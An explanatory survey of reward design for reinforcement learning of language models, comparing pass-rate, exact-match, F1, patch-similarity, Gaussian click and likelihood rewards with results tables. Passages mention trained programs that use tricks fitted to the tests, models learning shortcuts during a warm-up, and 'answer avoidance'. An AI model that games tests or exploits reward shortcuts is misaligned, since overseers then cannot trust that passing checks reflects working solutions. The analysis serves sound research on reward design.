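A reward for test pass rate is harder to earn with a useless program than a reward for running, because the program has to produce some correct outputs. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pass rate with an all-or-nothing reward, keeping all other settings the same. They trained three models with GRPO, and one of them also with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each run used no KL penalty and had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem, or about 14 passes through the 3,521 training problems.

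The table gives the results on 403 new problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, in percent.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all tests | Pass@1, test pass rate | Pass@16, all tests | Pass@16, test pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
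| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit made almost no difference to pass@1, except for Qwen3-4B, where it lowered the score by 2.2 points. Pass@16 fell in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. When LeetCode and LiveCodeBench are scored separately, pass@1 rose in four of the eight cases and fell in four, while pass@16 fell in seven and stayed the same in one.

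Li and colleagues conclude only that partial credit does not reliably help, and the drop in pass@16 is too small to support a stronger conclusion. In the first comparison, the model trained on full passes solved 231 test problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the model trained on test pass rate solved 224. The first model solved 15 problems that the second did not, and the second solved 8 that the first did not. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. For 97% of the training problems, either both models could solve the problem or neither could, so partial credit did not let the model solve a different set of problems.

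Partial credit did speed up early learning under GRPO: the DeepSeek model improved faster at first when rewarded by test pass rate, but the all-or-nothing run later caught up. Under RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation is responsible, and a simple case supports this. If one program in a group of 16 passes 10% of the tests and the others pass none, its advantage under GRPO is +3.87, the same as if it had passed every test, because the division cancels the size of the reward. Under RLOO, its advantage is 0.1, compared with 1 for a full pass.

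The model got plenty of graded feedback, so the lack of lasting improvement can't be explained by saying that programs tended to pass or fail all their tests together. Of the groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained three or more different values, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups passed some but not all of their tests.

### How a better score can lead away from a solution

Li and colleagues next looked at the direction of the updates. They took an early checkpoint from a GRPO run with test pass rate and found 392 problems on which every program in the group failed, but for which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could write a correct solution. For each problem they applied a small version of the GRPO update from that group alone. They then measured

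log(probability of the correct solution after the update) − log(probability before)

A positive number means the update made that solution more likely. An all-or-nothing reward would give zero here, because all the advantages would be zero. With test pass rate as the reward, the changes clustered tightly around zero. When Li and colleagues added a reworded copy of the correct solution to the group and gave it a reward of 1, the changes became clearly positive.

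The comparison with the added solution shows that the probe can detect progress, but not how much a real success would help, because the added program was a close copy of the one being measured. The probe also tracks only one correct solution over one update, so it would miss an update that made a different correct program more likely. An average effect near zero explains why partial credit fails to help, but not why it might do harm.

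Updates from programs in the same group often pointed in opposite directions. In one problem, the input is a grid of numbers, and the program must compute, for each cell, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. One program multiplied everything into a single enormous integer and divided by each cell in turn. It passed 84% of the tests and then timed out. Another program, which failed because of a logical error, was closer to a real solution but scored lower.

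To see what happens to the weights, suppose a group of four programs has test pass rates of 0.84, 0.20, 0.20 and 0. The mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. The third column of the table gives the GRPO advantages, and the last two columns show how they change when a fifth, correct program is added to the group.

| Program | Test pass rate | Advantage in the group of four | With a correct program, test pass rate | With a correct program, all-or-nothing |
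|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too slow for large inputs | 0.84 | +1.67 | +0.99 | −0.50 |
| Right method, one small bug | 0.20 | −0.35 | −0.63 | −0.50 |
| Wrong method | 0.20 | −0.35 | −0.63 | −0.50 |
| Crashes | 0 | −0.98 | −1.13 | −0.50 |
| Correct | 1 | not in the group | +1.40 | +2.00 |

In the group of four, training makes the slow program more likely because it gives correct answers on every small input. The nearly right program becomes less likely. It gets the same advantage as a program with the wrong method, because a single bug can spoil the output on almost every test.

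The last two columns suggest how partial credit could do harm later in training, when correct programs are more common. Rewarding test pass rate encourages the slow program about 70% as much as the correct one, while an all-or-nothing reward discourages it. The nearly right program has a negative advantage under both rewards.

Rewarding the test pass rate can also change which method earns the model more reward. Suppose the model can either write the slow program every time or attempt the fast method, which passes all the tests when it works and 20% of them when it doesn't. The fast method has a higher expected test pass rate only if it works more than 80% of the time. Under an all-or-nothing reward, it is the better choice if it ever works. This difference matters only while the model is unreliable, because always writing a correct program earns the highest reward in both cases.

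To find out how common such conflicts are, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct solution and identify what was wrong with it. They counted programs as helpful if they were close to the solution and easy to fix, and as harmful if they used a different core algorithm, relied on tricks that fit the tests, or were too slow. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. In 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds of program (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more of the tests than the best helpful one.

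The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge. The original judge, DeepSeek-R1, could see each program's test pass rate, and the figure fell to 41.9% when Li and colleagues hid it. Stricter instructions for labelling a program harmful lowered it to 21.7%, and a different judge, GPT-5.4, gave between 21.5% and 26.6%. The share of problems where the best harmful program outscored the best helpful one was steadier, at 29% to 37%. The categories are also debatable, since a program with a different algorithm may be the start of another correct solution, and programmers often write a slow version first and then speed it up. The conflict is real, but it may affect a quarter of these problems rather than more than half.

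### Giving hard tests more weight

If slow programs score well because most tests are easy, one possible fix is to give the hard tests more weight. Li and colleagues tried this with weights that approximated those used for Xiaomi's language model MiMo, since Xiaomi has not published all the details of its method. They used programs written by three models, including the DeepSeek model they then trained, to sort the tests into easy, medium and hard, and they kept the weights fixed throughout training. The DeepSeek model reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, slightly below its results when trained with the unweighted test pass rate.

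Wang and colleagues argue that weighting tests by difficulty does not go far enough, because there are so many easy tests. On 53% of the problems in their training data, more than nine in ten tests were ones that over 80% of the model's programs already passed. Their method, VeRPO, gives each test the weight

exp(−2s) ÷ n

where s is the share of programs in the group that pass the test and n is roughly the number of tests with a similar s. The numerator favours hard tests. Dividing by n makes a hundred tests of the same difficulty count about as much as one.

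Their example has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 | 50 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 | 5 |
| Test pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Reward with weights exp(−2s) | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| Reward with weights exp(−2s) ÷ n | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Before the division, an easy test has a weight of 0.15 and a hard one 0.67, but A still wins because it passes 40 more easy tests. After the division, B wins. Tests that every program passes have no influence in any version, because they add the same amount to each reward and to the average. The easy tests that cause trouble are the ones that most programs pass but some fail.

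Weighting the tests can't solve the whole problem, though. If the slow program passes every test that the nearly right one passes, and some others, it will score higher under any positive weights. A test that every program in the group fails can't distinguish between those programs either.

VeRPO adds two advantages, one computed from the weighted tests and the other from whether the program passes every test. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems, once with a single attempt per problem and once with up to four, showing the model the test results after each attempt. With a single attempt, VeRPO's average pass@1 across the benchmarks was 1.26 points higher than that of ordinary GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. With up to four attempts, it was 3.12 points higher on average and 8.83 points higher on a set of hard Codeforces problems. A 4-billion-parameter model also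 gained 3.53 points on average.

The most useful evidence comes from ablations. The table shows pass@1 in percent after training with several attempts. In the second row and the other rows that combine two rewards, the all-or-nothing reward includes VeRPO's small discount for each extra attempt.

| Reward | HumanEval-Plus | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench, hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
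| All-or-nothing, ordinary GRPO | 91.2 | 60.9 | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| All-or-nothing, VeRPO's version | 91.6 | 61.6 | 44.3 | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Test pass rate alone | 91.7 | 59.5 | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Test pass rate plus all-or-nothing | 92.1 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Difficulty weights plus all-or-nothing | 91.3 | 60.0 | 43.2 | 30.6 | 35.1 |
| VeRPO's weights alone | 92.3 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.6 |
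| VeRPO's weights plus all-or-nothing | 93.1 | 62.5 | 45.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

About three points of the Codeforces gain do not come from partial credit, because VeRPO's all-or-nothing version already scores 34.7%. Adding plain test pass rate to that version changes the five scores by between −0.4 and +1.4 points. Adding VeRPO's weights instead raises all five, by 0.9 to 5.8 points.

This is a good argument for dividing by the number of similar tests, but the division also changes the size of the reward. In the example above, a program that passes every test earns 21.7 with difficulty weights alone and 0.82 after the division. If the training code used the formulas as written, the difficulty-weighted reward would have far outweighed the all-or-nothing reward used alongside it, which is at most 1. Some of VeRPO's advantage over difficulty weights could therefore come from having two rewards of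 similar size. A fairer comparison would rescale the difficulty weights to add up to 1.

Wang and colleagues also found that dividing VeRPO's advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, lowered all five scores and cut the Codeforces result from 40.4% to 38.1%. This fits the earlier example in which a program that passed 10% of the tests got the same advantage as a correct one. The division speeds up early learning from small differences in test pass rate, whether or not those differences are meaningful.

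### Starting with partial credit, then dropping it

Partial credit seems to help most at the beginning of training, so a designer could use it as a warm-up. DELTA (2025) trains models first on test pass rate and then on full passes. Li and colleagues describe the aim as getting models to learn algorithms for synthetic tasks.

Li and colleagues tried a warm-up on their own problems, rewarding test pass rate for the first 256 updates and only full passes for the remaining 512. The DeepSeek model reached 40.6% on pass@1 and 57.8% on pass@16, compared with 40.6% and 57.6% when only full passes were rewarded throughout. The warm-up therefore avoided the lower pass@16 that came with test pass rate, but it brought no improvement over full passes alone at the one switching point they tried.

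A warm-up can raise the final result only if it leads the model to correct programs it would not otherwise have found. On the LeetCode and LiveCodeBench problems, models trained with all-or-nothing rewards learned well without a warm-up. A warm-up could matter more on tasks where nearly every rollout fails, as long as the easier tests require part of the right algorithm. If a model can pass those tests with a shortcut, it will learn the shortcut during the warm-up.

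### Why the results differ

Despite their different conclusions, Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that rewarding test pass rate alone works no better than an all-or-nothing reward. In Wang's experiments, it did worse on three of the five benchmarks. Neither group found a consistent gain from difficulty weights alone. They disagree about whether more careful weighting can help, but Li and colleagues did not test the kind of weighting VeRPO uses.

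Their weights were fixed before training, but VeRPO recomputes its weights for every group, so a test loses influence as the model learns to pass it. VeRPO also gives a large extra reward for passing every test. If the reward is just the fraction of tests passed, improving a program from 84% to 100% adds only 0.16. An additional all-or-nothing reward of 1 raises that gain to 1.16.

The number of attempts may also matter, because a program that passes most tests is more valuable if the model can see which ones failed and try again. VeRPO's average gain was more than twice as large with several attempts as with one, and Li and colleagues used a single attempt in all of their experiments. The studies also differ in what they measure. Wang and colleagues report only pass@1, so we can't tell from their results whether VeRPO lowers pass@16, the measure on which Li and colleagues saw the most consistent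 change.

Chance could account for some of the remaining differences, because neither paper reports repeating its training runs. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs that differed only in random seed, and calculated that detecting a 2-point difference reliably would take about 99 runs of each version. If the standard deviation in the two papers' experiments were only 1 point, the same formula gives four runs of each version. With Verma's figure, reliably detecting the 5.8-point gain from VeRPO's weights on Codeforces would still take about a dozen runs of each version.

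The starting success rate may explain the rest. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues began with a success rate of 0.09%, a better prompt and 32 rollouts per problem were enough. Both carry less risk than rewarding wrong programs. If the success rate is exactly zero, the model needs easier problems, examples to imitate, or partial credit for steps that a correct program must take.

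## Rewarding closeness to a reference: text, patches, coordinates and quantities

A programming problem comes with tests, but many tasks have only a reference, which is a known answer such as a name, a developer's fix for a bug or the position of a button. Designers can reward the model only when its answer matches the reference exactly, or give it more reward the closer its answer is.

Exact match fails a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, and a measure of closeness can give a wrong answer a high score because it looks like the right one. An experiment that compares the two methods therefore compares their scoring mistakes as well as the number of values the reward can take.

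### Word overlap and exact match

For short text answers, the usual measure of closeness is token F1. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "Marie Curie".

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
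| Marie Curie | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Marie Skłodowska Curie | Yes | 0 | 0.8 |
| Pierre Curie | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lise Meitner | No | 0 | 0 |
| No answer | No | 0 | 0 |

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) criticizes exact match for the second row and F1 for the third. It instead has another language model judge the answer, and even a fairly weak judge gave much better results than F1. But a judge adds cost and makes mistakes too, so many projects still choose between exact match and F1.

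In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared three rewards for training Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. The model could search Wikipedia several times before answering. They trained it with GRPO, using five rollouts per question, on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking two to four facts. The rewards were the exact-match score, F1, and F1 with a floor, which gave 0.1 to an answer that shared no words with the reference but had the right format.

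Each version was trained three times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the questions and the sampling of rollouts. The table shows the average percentage of exact matches on seven benchmarks with 51,713 questions in total. Each figure is the best score within the first 180 training steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
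| F1 with a floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |

The version trained on exact match got the fewest exact matches with every seed. It also had the lowest average F1 and the lowest score on a measure that counts any answer containing the reference as correct.

If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last all three times with probability 1/27, or about 0.04, and the probability that some one of the three rewards would do so is 1/9. Jayadas and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks on which they report its score, which inflates the scores by an unknown amount. They consider only the 6.9-point gap between F1 and exact match at seed 44 clearly larger than this inflation. When training at that seed continued to step 310, exact match rose to 31.8% and F1 to 35.2%, which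 halved the gap, so exact match may trail partly because it improves more slowly at first.

The deficit could come from groups in which every rollout gets zero reward. Early in training, about 4.6% of rollouts matched the reference exactly. If that rate were the same for every question, 79% of groups of five would contain no match and produce no update. F1 can still rank the wrong answers in such a group. Jayadas and colleagues favour this explanation, but they did not record how much rewards varied within groups. They note that larger groups might help as much as a graded reward. At the same success rate, only 47% of groups of 16 would contain no match.

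Their data also suggest that the F1 rewards mainly taught the model to finish within the token limit. At the start of training, almost two-thirds of rollouts reached the limit of 8,192 tokens and ended without a score. By the end, only about 1% did with either F1 reward, compared with between 10% and 36% with exact match. A finished wrong answer earns some reward on average under F1, but under exact match it earns the same as an unfinished one.

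The same pattern appeared on the test questions that required several facts. The model trained on exact match gave no usable answer 22.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with a floor. Among finished rollouts with two searches, the exact-match model was right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% for F1 with a floor. Each model finished a different set of questions, but these figures don't suggest that exact match produced worse answers. Adding a small reward for finishing to exact match might have closed much of the gap, but the experiment did not include that version.

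The floor also gave credit for well-formed wrong answers, which made the reward curves a misleading way to compare the versions. At seed 44, F1 with a floor reached the highest average reward during training, 0.358, but the lowest peak share of exact matches, 20.5%. The exact-match version's reward peaked at 0.216, with 21.6% exact matches.

### When the model stops answering

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with larger models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia. They used PPO, an algorithm whose baseline comes from a second network trained to predict the reward. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks, in percent.

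| Reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

The model trained with plain F1 as its reward did worse than the one trained with exact match, even when both were scored by F1. Its score sometimes dropped sharply during training. During these drops it gave far fewer answers, though the accuracy of those it did give stayed fairly steady. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance and attribute it to the reward being zero for both missing and wrong answers, which means the model can settle into the simpler behavior of not answering.

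That can't be the whole explanation. A missing answer also earns zero under exact match, and a wrong answer never earns partial credit there, so exact match should be at least as prone to the problem. Leaving out the answer doesn't maximize F1 either, because any answer that sometimes shares a word with the reference earns more on average. The collapse therefore looks like an instability in training rather than behavior that F1 rewards. Jayadas and colleagues also trained on plain F1 and saw no such collapse. The two experiments used different models, training questions and algorithms, so we can't tell which difference matters. Jayadas and colleagues report that R1-Searcher, a 7-billion-parameter system, also did better with F1 than with exact match, so model size alone is an unlikely cause.

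Xu and colleagues fixed the problem by subtracting 0.1 if the model never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered. If the model searched, a completely wrong answer then earned 0 and a missing answer earned −0.1, the same gap as with the 0.1 floor in the smaller experiment. Training became stable, and the scores rose above those for exact match. But the exact-match reward had no such penalties, so the improvement could come from F1, the penalties or both.

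With either fix, a model that doesn't know the answer earns a higher reward by guessing than by giving no answer. Designers who use one should track separately how often the model answers and how often it is right.

### Similarity between patches

A patch is a set of edits to a program's files. Running a large project's tests on every patch takes a lot of computing power and a working copy of the project's environment. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided this by comparing each patch with the one a developer had written. The reward was −1 for a patch in the wrong format. Otherwise it was the similarity that Python's standard text-comparison tool computes:

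2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both texts

Text similarity is a rough guide to whether code is correct. Suppose a line should read `if n >= 0`, where n is a whole number. The line `if n > -1` does the same thing and has a similarity of 0.78, while `if n >= 1` is wrong for n = 0 but has a higher similarity of 0.89.

Even so, the reward worked. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,600 steps of 512 rollouts each. Given the files that needed changes for 500 real bugs and one attempt at each, the model fixed 34.8% of the bugs, up from 5.4% before training. The share of its patches in the right format rose from 12.2% to 95.6%.

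They also trained a version that got 1 for an exact copy of the developer's patch and 0 for any other patch in the right format. It learned the format about as well, because it had the same −1 penalty for getting the format wrong, but it fixed fewer bugs. After more than 800,000 rollouts, its average reward was still close to zero, because real patches can take many forms and the model almost never reproduced the developer's text.

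This is strong evidence against using exact text match for patches, but little evidence against binary rewards in general. A reward of 1 for passing the project's tests would also be binary, but a correct patch would earn it however the model wrote it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity reward may discourage correct fixes that differ from the developer's.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, tried to reduce that problem by comparing patches by meaning instead of text. They asked a 72-billion-parameter model, Kimi-Dev, whether the new patch was similar in meaning to the developer's, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. The reward was fixed at 1 for an exact copy, 0 for unchanged code and −1 for a patch that the software could not read. They compared this method with text similarity, with and without a rule that set any similarity below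 0.5 to 0.

The table shows the percentage of bugs that a 14-billion-parameter model fixed. In the last two columns, the model had to work with four files that an automatic search had picked, and these might not include the right ones.

| Reward | Right files, one attempt | Right files, four attempts | Searched files, one attempt | Searched files, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
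| Text similarity | 42.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
| Text similarity, zero below 0.5 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Similarity in meaning | 43.0 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 56.4 |
| Similarity in meaning, zero below 0.5 | 42.9 | 57.0 | 42.1 | 56.8 |

*Nemotron-Cascade* concludes that text similarity below 0.5 is unreliable, while low scores for similarity in meaning are still informative. This is plausible because two patches can share a third of their characters just by containing ordinary code, whereas a judge's score of 0.3 rather than 0.1 may reflect a partly correct idea.

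The evidence for it is thin, however. Removing the low text scores improved the results by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and on 500 bugs, 0.2 points is a single bug. Removing the low scores for meaning lowered three results by 0.1 to 1.6 points and raised the fourth by 0.4. The comparison also did not include a binary version. For competitive programming, where tests were available, the same team rewarded only programs that passed every test.

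### Clicking on the right part of a screen

Software agents that operate a computer need to find the button or icon that an instruction refers to. The usual reward is 1 for a click inside the element's box and 0 for any other click, so a click one pixel outside the box earns the same as one on the other side of the screen.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replaced this with a reward that falls off smoothly from the centre of the element. The model draws a box, and the centre of that box counts as the click. If the click misses the target's centre by dx horizontally and dy vertically, it earns

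exp(−½ × [(dx ÷ σₓ)² + (dy ÷ σᵧ)²])

This reward is a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose horizontal and vertical widths, σₓ and σᵧ, are proportional to the target's size. In the main experiment, they are half the target's width and half its height. The model also earns a coverage reward for how much its box overlaps the target, with both boxes treated as Gaussians. If the boxes are the same size, the coverage reward is another Gaussian in the distance between their centres, twice as wide as the first.

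The table shows the reward for a click aimed at a button 100 pixels wide, assuming the click is at the right height and the model draws a box of the right size.

| Distance from centre | Inside the box (1 is a hit) | Gaussian, σ = 50 | Coverage, σ = 50 | Gaussian, σ = 200 | Gaussian, σ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 pixels (the edge) | 1 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
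| 100 pixels | 0 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 200 pixels | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 400 pixels | 0 | almost 0 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

A narrow Gaussian separates good clicks from excellent ones but gives distant misses almost no reward, while a wide one does the reverse. GRPO extends the useful range because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges even tiny differences. Suppose one click in a group of eight lands 200 pixels away and gets a reward of 0.0003 from the narrow Gaussian, while the others land much further away and get almost nothing. Under the plain formula, the closest click has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single perfect click would have among seven failures.

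Programmers usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and this limits the range. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantage of the click at 200 pixels drops to about 1.4. If the closest click were 250 pixels away, its advantage would be only 0.03. The coverage reward would still distinguish clicks at that distance because its curve is wider.

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as input, on about 100,000 examples and tested it on ScreenSpot-v2. They counted an answer as correct if the centre of the model's box fell inside the target.

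| Reward | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| Binary, centre inside the target | 87.4 |
| Binary, boxes overlap by more than half | 85.8 |
| Both binary rewards | 86.5 |
| Gaussian, but zero outside the target | 88.4 |
| Gaussian without coverage | 92.1 |
| Coverage alone | 90.2 |
| Gaussian and coverage | 93.3 |

A Gaussian reward that drops to zero outside the target scored only one point more than the best binary reward, and 4.9 points less than the full version. So most of the benefit appears to come from giving different rewards to different misses, and little from rewarding the centre of the target more than its edge.

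The binary versions may have been weak baselines, though. Tang and colleagues report 88.8% for the starting model, so training with any of the three binary rewards appears to have made it slightly worse. A better-tuned binary run might have narrowed the gap.

Accuracy was 92.9% when the Gaussian's σ was twice the target's size and 92.2% when it was three times. With σ at half the target's size, the main experiment reached 93.3%, but a separate run with the same formula is listed at 91.4%. If two runs with the same formula can differ by 1.9 points, these results can't show which width is best. A single width for all targets did clearly worse, at 87.8%. With a fixed width, a miss that is large for a small icon may reduce the reward no more than the same miss on a full-screen panel.

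Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, kept the reward at zero outside the target and graded only the hits. A click inside earns

1 + exp(−C × d²)

where d is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge, and C sets how quickly the bonus shrinks. If C were 2, for example, a click would earn 2 at the centre, 1.14 at the edge and nothing one pixel further out. The measure of distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical misses, each relative to the size of the box, so every point on the edge earns the same.

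This reward can't produce an update from a group in which every click misses. For such groups, Lian and colleagues made the task easier by cropping the screenshot to a smaller area that still contained the target, then sampling new clicks, up to four attempts in total. They chose the crop's position at random from several options so that the model couldn't learn to just click in the middle. Without this method, 19% to 38% of the screenshots in the first pass through the data would have contributed nothing.

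On ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, the graded reward improved the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10% and cropping improved it by 12.4%. If these are relative improvements, the graded reward added about 3.4 points, since the full system reached 37.9%. Both methods helped only slightly on ScreenSpot-v2, where the starting model was already accurate.

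One project handles the problem by scoring clicks that miss, and the other by changing the screenshot until some clicks hit. Their 7-billion-parameter models reached 47.5% and 44.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, respectively, but these scores don't show which method is better because the first model was trained on more than ten times as many examples.

### Boxes and numbers as rewards

A common measure for boxes is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a 100-pixel-wide box is 50 pixels too far to the right of a target of the same size, the two share 50 pixels of width and cover 150, so the score is one third. If it is 100 or 400 pixels too far, the score is 0. The reward is therefore graded only for boxes that overlap the target. Like a binary reward, it gives all distant misses the same score. One of the binary rewards that Tang and colleagues tested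 has a cutoff of 0.5, which even the box that is 50 pixels off would fail.

The coverage reward avoids the flat region, but a model that is unsure where the target is could earn more by drawing a box that is too wide. For a 100-pixel-wide button, a box of the right size placed 200 pixels away earns 0.14. A box three times as wide in the same place earns 0.52, because its wider bell curve overlaps more of the target's. This doesn't matter if only the box's centre counts, but it would in a task that required an accurate outline.

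A reward for numerical answers has to set how much a very large error counts. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and four rollouts give 90, 98, 104 and 1,000, the last because of a misplaced digit. The table shows each rollout's GRPO advantage under several rewards.

| Reward | 90 | 98 | 104 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the squared error | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Minus the absolute error | +0.57 | +0.59 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
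| Minus the absolute error, capped at 20 | −0.14 | +1.00 | +0.71 | −1.57 |
| exp(−error ÷ 10) | −0.31 | +1.13 | +0.66 | −1.48 |
| Binary, within 5 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

With squared or absolute error, the outlier causes nearly all the variation in reward, so the other three answers get almost the same advantage. The update discourages 1,000 but barely distinguishes 98 from 90, which even the binary reward does better in this group. A cap or an exponential limits the outlier's influence and restores the differences in advantage among the reasonable answers.

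Capping the penalty for large errors can remove the training signal for a model that starts far from the truth. If the four answers were 300, 500, 800 and 1,000, all would receive the capped reward of −20, and every advantage would be zero. The designer could start with a wide range and narrow it as the model improves, or base the reward on the logarithm of the answer, so that 200 and 50 count as equally far from 100.

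The scale of the errors matters too. An error of 5% is 5 when the correct answer is 100 and 50,000 when it is a million. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so prompts with large numbers would dominate training unless the designer rescaled the errors. GRPO does divide by it, which removes differences in scale between prompts. But it then gives errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 the same advantages as errors of 100, 200 and 300, so it pushes the model just as hard on a question the model has nearly mastered. Dividing each error by the correct answer also puts prompts on one scale, but it favours low answers when the model is uncertain, as does the percentage error that many business forecasters use.

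A cap can also change the best answer. For the train that is 10, 20 or 90 minutes late with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the best forecast under absolute error is 20. If errors count for at most 30 minutes, a forecast of 20 has an expected penalty of 11.5 and a forecast of 10 has 11, so 10 becomes the best answer. The cap makes a 90-minute delay count for less, which may be the opposite of what someone with a flight to catch needs. The width of a Gaussian reward also affects the best forecast, which is close to the most likely value when the Gaussian is very narrow and close to the mean when it is very wide.

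### Using the probability of the reference answer

A reward can also measure how likely the model was to give the reference answer, without sampling an answer. The model writes its reasoning, then the training program inserts the reference answer and computes the model's probability of giving it. This requires a known answer but no verifier.

If there is only one reference text and the model gives it a probability of 0.02 after some reasoning, a sampled answer would earn 0.02 on average under exact match. Rewarding the reasoning with 0.02 directly removes the randomness of sampling the answer, which is the reverse of replacing a score with a coin flip.

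The benefit is largest when success is rare. Suppose a group has eight rollouts, four with useful reasoning that gives the reference a probability of 0.02, and four with poor reasoning that gives it a probability of 0.001. With exact match, the chance that at least one of the eight sampled answers is correct is about 8%, so the group usually produces no update. With the probability as the reward, every such group produces an update towards the useful reasoning.

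The probability also depends on the weights, so training can differentiate it. If z is the reasoning, r(z) the probability of the reference after it and π(z) the probability of the reasoning itself, the gradient of the average reward is the average of

r(z) × [∇log π(z) + ∇log r(z)]

The first term is an ordinary policy gradient for the reasoning. The second is next-token training on the reference answer, with more weight when the reasoning has made that answer likely. The method therefore combines a reward with a loss that trains the model on the right answer.

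Some designers may prefer to use the logarithm of the reference's probability as the reward, which is minus the cross-entropy of the reference, but this changes the goal. Suppose one policy's reasoning always gives the reference a probability of 0.1, while another's gives it 0.5 half the time and 0.001 the other half. The second policy is right more often, about 25% of the time compared with 10%, but its average log reward is lower, at −3.80 compared with −2.30. This is because the log reward penalizes reasoning that nearly rules out the correct answer much more heavily than exact match does.

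Without reasoning, maximizing the log-probability of the reference is ordinary cross-entropy training. In the ImageNet experiment from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, cross-entropy training did much better than REINFORCE with pass/fail verdicts, but little better than MaxRL with enough guesses. The experiment used single labels, so the result may not carry over to long reasoning, where the model must also learn which reasoning makes the answer likely.

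A likelihood reward also shares the main weakness of exact match, which is that it penalizes correct answers worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "42" and the model gives "forty-two" a probability of 0.9 and "42" a probability of 0.05, the reward is 0.05. Long references make this worse. A 20-token answer has a probability of only about 0.01 even if the model gives every token 0.8, and a single unexpected word can lower it much further. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens makes references of different lengths easier to compare, but it doesn't give credit for a correct paraphrase. A likelihood reward therefore suits short answers with one standard form better than patches or explanations, which can be correct in many ways.

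## Rewarding honest confidence as well as correct answers

People reading a model's output see its answer and perhaps a statement of how sure it is, but not the probability it gives to a reference answer. A pass/fail reward does not train the model to make its stated confidence accurate.

Suppose a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 20% chance of being right. If the reward is 1 for the right date and 0 for anything else, guessing earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore has a higher average reward than "I don't know" whenever it has any chance of being right. Adding "I'm 99% sure" or "this is a wild guess" doesn't change the reward, because the verifier checks only the date.

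### A price for wrong answers

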